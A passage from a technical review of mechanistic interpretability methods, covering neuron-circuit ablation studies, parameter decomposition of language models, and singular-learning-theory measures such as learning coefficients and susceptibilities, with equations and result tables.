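Nanda also worries that understanding neurons individually won't guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models (*Media Monitor*, 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, since researchers can know most neurons' main functions and still know very little about how they interact.

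Goodfire illustrates neurons working together with a riddle about *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar", but removing 18 neurons changes its answer to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. He couldn't run a model that large, so he chose groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each.

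His first experiment shows how ablation can mislead. In a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either. The neurons' activations were nearly constant across questions, so there was no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

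The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the first step alone, which asks for the main character. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the right one. Doing the same with random neurons never had this effect. The whole group was rarely necessary, and the smallest subset that changed the answer had one to eight neurons.

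In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was much more common when the model was less confident. It happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's initial lead was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is only suggestive.

Simple addition could explain much of the pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons change the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the lead is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The wiring is the same in both cases, so finding several sufficient groups doesn't show that the network has backup circuits.

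The effects of Yavuz's neurons were nearly additive, though on average a subset had somewhat less effect than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than his threshold. This is mildly reassuring about the problem in Nanda's socks example, but Yavuz selected neurons largely for their individual effects, so he could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

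The groups also worked on rephrased versions of the same question but had little effect on other questions. A typical group lowered the lead on its own question by more than 150%, enough to reverse it, but lowered it by only 9% to 18% on others. Mapping the neurons for one question therefore reveals little about which neurons matter for another, and a full graph would need evidence from many questions.

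### From neurons to edges

Almost all of the evidence that neurons can serve as nodes relies on interventions. Tigges and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap all switched neurons off to test their conclusions. But a researcher who accepts those conclusions could use neurons as nodes in another model of the same kind without repeating the experiments, so building the graph may not require interventions even though validating the units does.

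The edges are harder because a neuron multiplies two quantities. Each direct connection therefore has two weights, one into the gate and one into the other factor, and the effect of either depends on the rest of the stream. An earlier neuron that writes only to $u$ has a large effect when the gate is open and almost none when it is closed. RelP needs a convention to combine the two paths into a single edge. If the factors are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient would assign 6 to each, for a total of 12. Arora and colleagues halve both values, which makes the total correct but doesn't show that the two inputs deserve equal credit.

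They also freeze the attention patterns, as attribution graphs do, so attention itself remains unexplained. Attention heads have nothing quite like neurons to serve as nodes. For any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size,

$$W_OW_V=(W_OR^{-1})(RW_V),$$

so one can mix the internal coordinates through which a head carries information without changing what it outputs. A graph that includes attention must therefore treat each head as one large unit or find some other way to divide its weights.

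## Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into pieces so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. It doesn't rely on natural units, which attention heads lack. A piece can belong to an MLP or an attention block, and it can span many neurons or several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a small language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the most developed version of the method.

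### Pieces and their causal importance

The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta.$$

Each term $u_cv_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of an activation with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever these terms leave out, so the total always equals the original matrix. Unlike in singular value decomposition, the number of terms $C$ can exceed the number of rows and columns, which allows for superposition.

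Infinitely many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. To choose between them, the method assumes that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. The causal importance of a piece on an input $x$, written $g_c(x)$, ranges from 0, where removing all or part of the piece leaves the model's output unchanged, to 1, where removing even part of it changes the output. Measuring causal importance directly would take too many runs of the model, so a second neural network learns to predict it from the model's activations.

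During training, the method repeatedly runs the model with altered weights, in which it multiplies each piece by a mask

$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength whatever $r_c$ is. A piece with an importance of 0.4 can have any strength between 0.4 and 1, and a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength at all. The remainder always counts as unneeded. The full loss has five terms:

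$$\mathcal L=\beta_1\mathcal L_{\mathrm{adv}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rand}}+\beta_3\,\mathbb E_x\sum_c g_c(x)^p+\beta_4\,\mathbb E_x\sum_c g_c(x)^p\log_2\!\Big(1+\sum_{x'}g_c(x')^p\Big)+\beta_5\mathcal L_{\Delta}.$$

The first two terms measure how much the altered model's predictions differ from the original's when $r_c$ takes the worst values an optimiser can find and when it takes random values. The third penalises the number of pieces the model needs at each token position, and the last penalises a large remainder.

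The fourth term discourages pieces that do several jobs. Suppose the model does two unrelated jobs, each on a different 50 tokens of a batch. Before averaging, the third term counts 100 uses whether one piece does both jobs or each job has its own piece. The fourth term is 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 666 with a shared piece and 2 × 50 × log₂ 51 ≈ 567 with separate pieces. Splitting a single job in two doesn't help, because the model would then need both halves every time. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of pieces doing two jobs, with the job depending on whether the activation pointed along $v_c$ or against it.

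### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

Removing all the unneeded pieces together and comparing the outputs once would be simpler, but pieces that have nothing to do with the network's computation can pass that test. Suppose a matrix leaves two-dimensional vectors unchanged, and the training data contain three unit vectors, at 0°, 60° and 120°. A sensible decomposition has one piece for each coordinate, and the vectors at 60° and 120° need both. A spurious one has a piece $xx^{\top}$ for each training vector $x$. With all the other pieces removed, each piece still reproduces its own vector exactly, so no training vector needs more than one piece. By this test the spurious decomposition is better, although it is only a lookup table of the training data.

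The lookup table fails if other pieces are allowed to stay on. On the input (1, 0), leaving the 60° piece on adds (0.25, 0.43), which makes the output (1.25, 0.43) instead of (1, 0). The sensible decomposition passes because the second coordinate of (1, 0) is zero, so the piece for that coordinate adds nothing at any strength.

Removing all the seemingly unneeded pieces at once can also hide the importance of pieces whose effects cancel. In the example network with hidden units $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $r$, treat each weight as a piece. When $x_1=1$, removing the weights from $h_2$ to $y$ and from $r$ to $y$ together leaves the output at 1, but removing only the first gives 0 and removing only the second gives 2. VPD therefore requires the output to stay the same when unneeded pieces are removed in any combination and by any amount, so both weights count as necessary.

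The rule also affects whether small circuits can be combined into a full graph. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another, the combined sets should still reproduce both outputs, because each set still works when the other's pieces are added. Circuits that pass only the weaker test aren't guaranteed to combine this way.

### From attribution-based to adversarial decomposition

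Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Each component was a complete set of weights for the whole network, so 100 components took as much memory as 100 networks. For each input, the method estimated the components' importance from gradients, kept the top $k$, and trained them to reproduce the output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list three faults besides memory use: researchers had to choose $k$ in advance, the method found the known mechanisms of toy models only within a narrow range of settings, and gradients are often a poor guide to causal importance.

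The stochastic method replaced whole sets of weights with rank-one pieces, and gradients with learned causal importances. It drew the masks at random, so any combination could occur. It recovered the mechanisms of all the toy models used to test its predecessor, and of two harder ones on which the predecessor had failed. Another branch of this research decomposes gradients of the loss instead of the weights.

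In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. They began with a two-layer attention model trained to copy the token that had followed an earlier marker. The method found a single piece in each query and key matrix and in the first layer's value matrix, which together form the two steps of an induction circuit. It found 11 pieces in the second layer's value matrix, probably because that matrix must convey which of 128 tokens to copy. The decomposed model's outputs matched the original's almost perfectly, but its first-layer attention patterns did not. Attention at most positions has no effect on this task, so the mismatch may be harmless, but it shows that two models can have nearly the same outputs and different attention patterns.

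Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Across the whole model, 96 pieces were active. Two of them, in the first MLP block, responded only to "obe" and "Bryant". Suppressing their directions in the original model made "basketball" much less likely and had little effect on the golf sentence. After a similar edit for Woods, the model could still name him as golf's most famous athlete, so the piece was used only to get from the athlete to the sport. With so little data, most of the model goes unused, and training can build new computation from those pieces. They reduced this risk by also replacing only some of the layers at a time.

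When thousands of pieces are unneeded, the random amounts in the masks tend to average out, so the most damaging combinations almost never occur. VPD searches for these combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting the values of $r_c$ to change the output as much as possible. This search and the penalty on frequent use are VPD's main additions to the stochastic method.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

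Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on The Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into pieces, but not the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They allowed 38,912 pieces, and about 10,000 were used. Each token position needed 205 pieces on average, or 2.1% of those in use.

The table gives the model's loss under different masks, without the remainder. The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

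| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Using all the pieces works well because their sum is nearly the original matrix. The last two rows better test whether the 205 pieces explain the output, and in those rows the model performs about as well as it did a tenth of the way through training. Inserting a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 caused a similar drop in performance, but that dictionary replaced only one layer, while these pieces replace all of them. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in how efficiently they used their training.

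The search for damaging combinations gave worse results. After 20 steps, the average divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 160 steps it was 25.3, which is worse than giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore have a large effect on the predictions.

But perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, because requiring it could rule out decompositions that are correct in every useful sense. Under superposition, unneeded pieces still respond slightly to most activations, and an optimiser can combine many of these small effects into a large one. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations researchers would realistically want to perform, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

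More encouragingly, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that decompositions with half, twice and four times as much capacity used about the same number of pieces. By contrast, transcoders given more capacity split their features into ever narrower ones. The stable count is some evidence that the number of pieces reflects the network rather than the researcher's settings, though two decompositions with the same number of pieces could still contain different ones.

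The comparison with transcoders is less one-sided on other measures. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting them. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the methods on matching objectives, VPD lost this advantage, but it degraded less on objectives it hadn't been trained on. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided that importances below 0.1 counted as zero. VPD's clearest advantage is that any combination of its pieces is a possible set of weights for the original architecture, while a transcoder is a different kind of network and may compute its outputs differently from the original.

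### Attention spread over several heads

VPD also divides attention matrices, which transcoders leave whole. Its pieces don't depend on a head's internal coordinates, because mixing those coordinates changes how a piece is written but not its effect on the model. Most of the query and key pieces spanned several heads.

If $u_c^h$ is the part of a piece that belongs to head $h$, the matrix that determines where the head attends becomes a sum over pairs of query and key pieces:

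$$W_{QK}^{h}=\sum_{c,c'}v_{Q,c}\,\big(u_{Q,c}^{h}\cdot u_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,v_{K,c'}^{\top}.$$

The number in brackets is almost a measure of how strongly two pieces interact, but it needs three adjustments. The lengths of $u$ and $v$ are arbitrary, the model rotates queries and keys according to the distance $\tau$ between two tokens, and the sign depends on whether each piece's activation is usually positive or negative. The static interaction strength takes account of all three:

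$$S_{c,c'}^{h}(\tau)=s_c\,s_{c'}\,\|v_{Q,c}\|\,\|v_{K,c'}\|\;\big(u_{Q,c}^{h}\big)^{\top}R_\tau\,u_{K,c'}^{h},$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation and $s_c$ and $s_{c'}$ are the usual signs. Bushnaq and colleagues then standardised the values within each head. Apart from the signs, which come from recordings of normal runs, everything in the formula comes from the weights.

In the second layer, one query piece was important on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%. In several heads, their interaction was strongest at short distances, which suggested that the pair makes the heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query pieces had little effect. The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, and different heads use that pair to attend to earlier sentence or clause boundaries at different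 distances.

Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with a key piece that responds to "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", but they often link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. A researcher who treated whole heads as nodes would see all these behaviours mixed together.

### Graphs of pieces

To connect the pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs, with arrows of size

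$$A_{s\to t}=g_s\,a_s\,\frac{\partial^{*}a_t}{\partial a_s},$$

where $a_s=v_s\cdot x$ is the activation of the source piece, $g_s$ is its causal importance, and the star means that the gradient skips paths through other pieces. They then looked for the pieces the model needs for a single prediction.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces are enough if the only requirement is that all the others can be removed together. They form two paths, one carrying information about gender from "princess" to the position of "lost", and the other starting from the verb and making pronouns more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. But the probability fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser chose which of the other pieces to leave on, and how strongly. Pruning with such an optimiser left 150 pieces, and the probability was then 0.443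 with the optimiser setting the rest.

The six pieces are enough to promote "her", but the graph omits much of the computation that keeps the network from predicting other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw. However, attacks of this kind, like other ablations, can put the network into states that no input would produce.

A more direct check uses another prompt, an expression that opens with an angle bracket. The model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating certain second-layer attention pieces in the original model lowers this to 0.015. Ablating the same pieces from the pruned graph, with everything outside it switched off, leaves the probability near 1. With the optimiser choosing the masks, the probability falls to 0.021, much closer to the original model's result.

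The pieces can also be edited by hand. One piece in the third layer's MLP responds to the "eyes" of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues changed its writing direction to promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit needed no training, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The team had also picked a task with unusually well-separated pieces, so the result shows that such edits are possible, but not how often they work.

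### Larger models

According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, if simple pieces add up to the original weights, preserve behaviour and are each rarely important, there is reason to be confident that they reflect real computational structure. It is less clear that training can produce such pieces in larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on one matrix from each of three models. A language model was shown four texts on which a piece was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

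| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with an added local objective | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Activation-supported decomposition | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The last method, their own, learns features of the activations and pieces of the weights together, with one feature switching each piece on or off. It trains the active pieces to reproduce the weight matrix's output on recorded activations, so training needs no ablations or comparison of the model's final outputs. Removing pieces chosen for their effect on one feature of Qwen-3-8B was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random pieces. For VPD the figure was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

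Cao and colleagues tested VPD, a competitor's method, one matrix at a time, and a team that knew it better might have got better results. But even when they ignored weak importances, as VPD's inventors recommend, its scores on the larger models stayed near chance. However, their tests don't measure whether the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. Their own method doesn't require this, nor does it require the pieces to add up to the original matrix. It could therefore find clear, useful pieces that describe what the matrix does on typical data but not how the weights are organised.

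Their work also shows that the two families of methods overlap. A transcoder is a special case of their formulation in which a feature's encoder direction is $v_c$, its decoder direction is $u_c$, and the feature switches the piece on or off.

### Sparse factors without ablation

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, drop learned importances altogether. They approximate a matrix as a product $AB$ in which most entries of both factors are zero. Each unit reads through one column of $A$ and writes through one row of $B$, so it has few connections on either side. To find the factors, they minimise

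$$\mathbb E_h\,\|hW-hAB\|^2$$

over recorded activations $h$ (written here as rows), with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, this came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of data, where transcoders and a modified VPD needed about a million. Circuits made of these units also needed fewer connections to do the same tasks, and the advantage held in a model with 27 billion parameters. Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more connections, so the benefit comes from sparsity and not from factorising as such.

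Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once was harder because the errors accumulated. The loss was 3.90, and it fell to 3.44 only after Yan and colleagues retrained the nonzero entries to predict text. Retraining improves the replacement but weakens the claim that its weights are just the original model's weights in another form.

One variant needs no data because it minimises $\|W-AB\|_F^2$, the squared error in the weights. With 75% fewer nonzero entries than the original matrix, its relative error was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But its predictions were worse, because it counts errors equally in all directions, including those that activations rarely take. Its units were still usable in task circuits.

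This method finds its units without running the model, so that step requires no interventions. But Yan and colleagues still used gradients and ablation to choose the units for a particular circuit and test them. The residual stream also has no special coordinates, so a sparse unit that writes to only a few of them isn't necessarily simpler to understand.

### Does parameter decomposition avoid interventions?

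VPD can reasonably be considered an alternative to interventions. It produces a single list of weights that applies to every input. After training, the second network uses an ordinary run to predict which pieces matter, and calculating the static interaction strength requires only the weights and a few signs. Researchers don't have to choose a task or a unit to patch, which removes one of the main obstacles to a full map.

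However, the method defines a needed piece by the effect of removing it, and it learns the pieces by running altered networks throughout training. Khemais's proof implies that altering weights instead of activations makes no difference. VPD therefore still depends on interventions. It runs an enormous number of them automatically and stores the results in a reusable form.

The same objection does not apply to activation-supported decomposition or sparse factors, which learn their units from recordings, weights or both. It is not known whether these methods can exclude spurious pieces without an ablation test. Good reconstruction alone doesn't exclude them, since the lookup table in the earlier example reconstructs its data perfectly. Nor does requiring the pieces to sum to the weights, because a remainder can always make up the difference. Limiting the size of the remainder and the number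 of pieces may help, but nobody has shown that this is enough.

### From pieces to a full graph

Even a perfect list of pieces would still need to be grouped to give a circuit topology, because a mechanism may use several pieces in different matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues cluster pieces that tend to be important at the same token position. This misses mechanisms that work across positions, such as an induction head, whose query and key pieces may never be important at the same position. The causal importances also can't separate two mechanisms that the network always uses together.

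Redundant connections are another difficulty. In the example network, the weights from $x_1$ to $h_1$ and from $x_1$ to $h_2$ back each other up when $x_1=1$, so a penalty on the number of needed pieces favours marking only one of them as important, and the choice is arbitrary. Both weights remain in the decomposition, but the importances on that input don't show the redundancy.

The edges between pieces are the least developed part. Ten thousand pieces form about 50 million pairs, each a possible edge. The attribution graphs give the size of each edge on one prompt, but not the function that turns one piece's activity into another's, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. Gradients can also understate an edge's effect where attention weights are already close to 0 or 1. A preliminary analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that MLP pieces interact more simply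 than they might have.

Cao and colleagues get closer to a global edge. They score a connection from an earlier piece to a later one as

$$\mathbb E\big[g_{t}\,e_s\big]\;(u_s\cdot v_t),$$

where $e_s$ is the amount the earlier piece writes and $g_t$ indicates whether the later one is active. Like the adjusted virtual weights, this combines the weights with recordings of normal runs. In a decomposition of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces, it linked pieces for repeated names and for induction to a later attention head that helps with the Mary-and-John task, as earlier circuit research would predict. Removing a query piece and a key piece from that head's weights largely suppressed the expected attention pattern. But the score averages over inputs, so a connection that excites on some inputs and inhibits on others can average out to zero.

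## Inferring structure from how the loss responds

Parameter decomposition finds its pieces by repeatedly damaging a network's weights. Another approach studies how the loss changes when the weights change slightly from their trained values. If two weights have related functions, a change in one may compensate for a change in the other, so the shape of the loss can indicate which weights work together. This approach doesn't require patching activations or choosing a task, because the loss covers everything in the data.

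Suppose the loss in the example network is the squared error, and we add $u$ to the weight from $h_1$ to $r$ and $v$ to the weight from $h_2$ to $r$. When $x_1=1$, $r$ becomes $1+u+v$ and the output becomes $1-u-v$. When $x_1=0$, nothing changes. The loss averaged over the four inputs therefore rises by $\tfrac12(u+v)^2$, which is zero when $v=-u$. This valley of equally good weights exists because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal and $r$ adds them.

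### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that deals with such valleys. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how quickly good settings of the weights run out as the standard gets stricter. If $K(w)$ is the rise in loss at weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$, then, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

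$$\mathrm{volume}\{w \text{ near } w^*: K(w)<\varepsilon\}\;\propto\;\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

In the valley above, the settings with $K<\varepsilon$ form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=½$. If the loss had risen by $u^2+v^2$ instead, these settings would form a disc whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ would be 1. Each direction in which the loss curves upward normally adds ½ to $\lambda$, and a direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing.

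A simpler measure would use the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) to count the directions with nonzero curvature. This gives the right answer for both the strip and the disc. But as *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out, the loss can also rise like a fourth power, or the best settings can form a cross. For $K=u^4$, the curvature at the minimum is zero, although $\lambda=¼$. A cross appears when a signal passes through two weights in turn and the output should be zero. Then $K=u^2v^2$, and the curvature is zero where both weights are zero, although $\lambda=½$ there.

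Flat directions also break methods that need the inverse of the Hessian, such as classical influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example. Elliott and Murfet (2026) note in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that this inverse doesn't exist when some direction has no curvature, but that averages and covariances over nearby weights are still well defined.

Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. They take small steps along the gradient with added noise, so that a setting $w$ comes up with a probability proportional to

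$$\exp\!\big(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and $\gamma$ keeps it near the trained weights. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) explains the idea: the flatter the surroundings, the more easily the sampler finds points of low loss, and the lower the estimate. Sampling only one attention head's weights gives a coefficient for that head. It indicates how tightly the data constrain the head, but not what the head does or what it connects to.

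### Susceptibilities

Physicists learn about a material's structure by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring the response. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, adapted this to networks, with a slight change in the data as the field. They mix a small share $h$ of new data, such as computer code, into the original data. For a component $C$, they consider $\phi_C$, the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary. Its susceptibility is

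$$\chi_C=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\Delta L\big],$$

where $\langle\cdot\rangle_h$ is the average over nearby weights and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The second equality makes the method practical, because it gives the response from samples drawn with the original data, without any retraining. It holds because new data make the settings that predict them well more probable, which shifts the average of $\phi_C$ if it tends to be higher or lower at those settings.

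The new data can be a single token in its context. Suppose three samples of a head's weights raise the average loss by 1, 2 and 3 units. If they raise the loss on one token by 2, 4 and 6, then $\Delta L$ varies as 1, 2 and 3, and the susceptibility is −⅔. If they change the loss on another token by −1, −2 and −3, the susceptibility is +4/3. Damaging the head therefore worsens the prediction of the first token and improves that of the second. Baker and colleagues compare each susceptibility with the head's average. They interpret a value below the average to mean that the head promotes the token, and a value above it to mean that the head suppresses the token.

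They tested this on a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. For each layer, they arranged the susceptibilities in a matrix with a row for every token and a column for every head, then found its principal components. The first component was similar for all heads and accounted for over 95% of the variance. It mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second separated every head that earlier research had assigned to the induction circuit from all the other heads. The same split appeared in four separately trained models. The third was related to closing brackets, and its five positively weighted heads included three that ablations had linked to bracket matching.

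Nothing in the calculation refers to induction, so this is a real success. But the second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and Baker and colleagues could recognise it partly because they already knew the circuit. The susceptibilities also correlated very little with the changes in loss after ablation, so they contain different information, but ablating a head isn't enough to check them.

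Susceptibilities can also show when structure forms. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked them through training and showed the induction circuit emerging, along with a previously unknown structure for counting spacing tokens. *Patterning* (2026) changed the training data to give induction patterns more weight, and the model's response to them grew earlier and more steeply.

### Larger models

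In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They computed the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar values. The clusters reflect what a token does as well as which token it is. For example, an asterisk falls into one group of clusters when it means multiplication and into another when it marks emphasis. About half the clusters (50.8%) matched a sparse autoencoder feature from a larger Pythia model.

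The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but new searches of those larger models found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest this may be partly because sampling is harder with more weights. Sampling each component separately also adds computation.

By September 2026 the method had been applied to a model with 9 billion parameters, though for a different purpose. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used it to reduce bias in a reward model, which scores chatbot answers and tends to favour long or heavily formatted ones. They measured how each training example affected the loss on three groups of test questions, reweighted the examples accordingly, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points where style pointed to the wrong answer and fell by 14.0 points where it pointed to the right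 one, while overall accuracy barely changed. This is good evidence that susceptibilities can guide changes in training, but it provides none about circuits, because they measured responses in test losses rather than in parts of the network.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) make the most direct comparison with a circuit found by interventions. They used ablation, patching and probes to find a circuit in Pythia-1B that closes nested brackets, made up of 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. Separately, they measured the loss around each component's weights at 154 points in training.

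At the end of training, the learning coefficients ranked the components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although no circuit had been identified for those. When a component's total curvature changed between one point in training and the next, the effect of ablating it tended to change too (a median correlation of 0.51). But the correlation was almost as high, 0.50, between each component's curvature and the typical ablation effect across the whole model. Curvature therefore mostly tracked a trend that all the components shared, so it is a poor guide to which of them is forming a circuit.

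The study also casts doubt on earlier estimates. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the trained solution. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this left the samples almost unaffected by the loss. Ji and colleagues instead restricted their samples to a region where predictions stayed nearly the same. In that region, curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and the fourth-power correction was typically about 0.03% of it at one representative setting. The curvatures also had no clear gap between constrained and free directions, so the count of constrained directions kept growing as the sampler became more sensitive. The mathematical objection to curvature still holds, but the more general theory added little in this model.

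### Local loss landscape decomposition

A single coefficient or a row of susceptibilities describes a component the researcher has already chosen. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, also try to find the components. They treat a subnetwork as a direction in weight space, meaning a list of how much to change each weight. Changing the weights along most of these directions should have no effect on the output for any one input.

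For each input, they pick another input at random and measure the divergence $D$ between the two outputs. The gradient $\nabla_W D$ shows how changing each weight would bring the outputs closer together or move them apart. They then train two matrices so that

$$\nabla_W D\approx V_{\mathrm{out}}\,\Lambda\,V_{\mathrm{in}}\,\nabla_W D.$$

$V_{\mathrm{in}}$ turns the gradient into a score for each subnetwork, $\Lambda$ keeps only the largest scores, and $V_{\mathrm{out}}$ rebuilds the gradient from them. The columns of $V_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the subnetworks, which have low rank to save memory. This resembles a sparse autoencoder trained on gradients instead of activations.

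The method worked well on toy networks whose subnetworks were easy to predict. One network compressed five features into two dimensions, and each subnetwork carried one feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Another computed ten weighted sums of ten features, so different features had to share weights. The method again found one subnetwork per feature, with an error of 6.4%. When features were active in groups of five, it found one subnetwork per group.

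The hardest test used a network with four hidden layers that squared each of five inputs. Each subnetwork still corresponded to a single input, but the error was 32%, probably in large part because the settings allowed an average of only half a subnetwork per example. Moving the weights along one subnetwork's direction mainly changed the matching output, even for fairly large moves.

Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of a small story-writing model into 100 subnetworks. Many were easy to interpret, including one that mattered most after "Once upon". But the error was 40%, and for real models there is no list of correct subnetworks to compare the results with.

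### From groups to arrows

The loss surface alone doesn't show the direction in which signals flow. If a signal $x$ passes through a weight $a$ and then a weight $b$, the output is $abx$. The loss depends only on this product, so reversing the order of the weights wouldn't change it. Anyone with the network's files can get the direction from the order of the layers, as Ji and colleagues do by drawing an edge from each component to every component in a later layer.

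A harder problem is that two components can interact through the loss when neither feeds the other, so even a strong interaction wouldn't establish an edge. The changes $u$ and $v$ interact because both affect $r$, even though no arrow connects $h_1$ and $h_2$. Ji and colleagues measured such interactions for 43 pairs of components in their circuit, including 28 pairs of first-layer heads, which can't feed each other. They also compared the measure with how far the effect of ablating two components together differed from the sum of their separate effects. The correlation was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for other pairs.

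Susceptibilities have the same limitation. In a physical simulation, Elliott and Murfet used a matrix of responses to recover three regions of a magnetic grid, including a wall between two of them. But neighbouring magnets influence each other equally, so that system has no direction of influence to find. Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately, so their second component shows that certain heads in both layers respond to induction patterns, but not that the earlier heads feed the later ones. Gordon and colleagues link clusters into networks, such as one running from opening to closing HTML tags, but those links record which kinds of token come earlier in the text, not which part of the model feeds another.

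Loss landscape decomposition gets closest to a wiring diagram because one subnetwork can include weights from several layers. In the toy network for weighted sums, Chrisman and colleagues multiplied the weights along each subnetwork's path and recovered the sums' true coefficients with an $r^2$ of 0.92. They decomposed the real models only one block at a time, which can't reveal connections between blocks.

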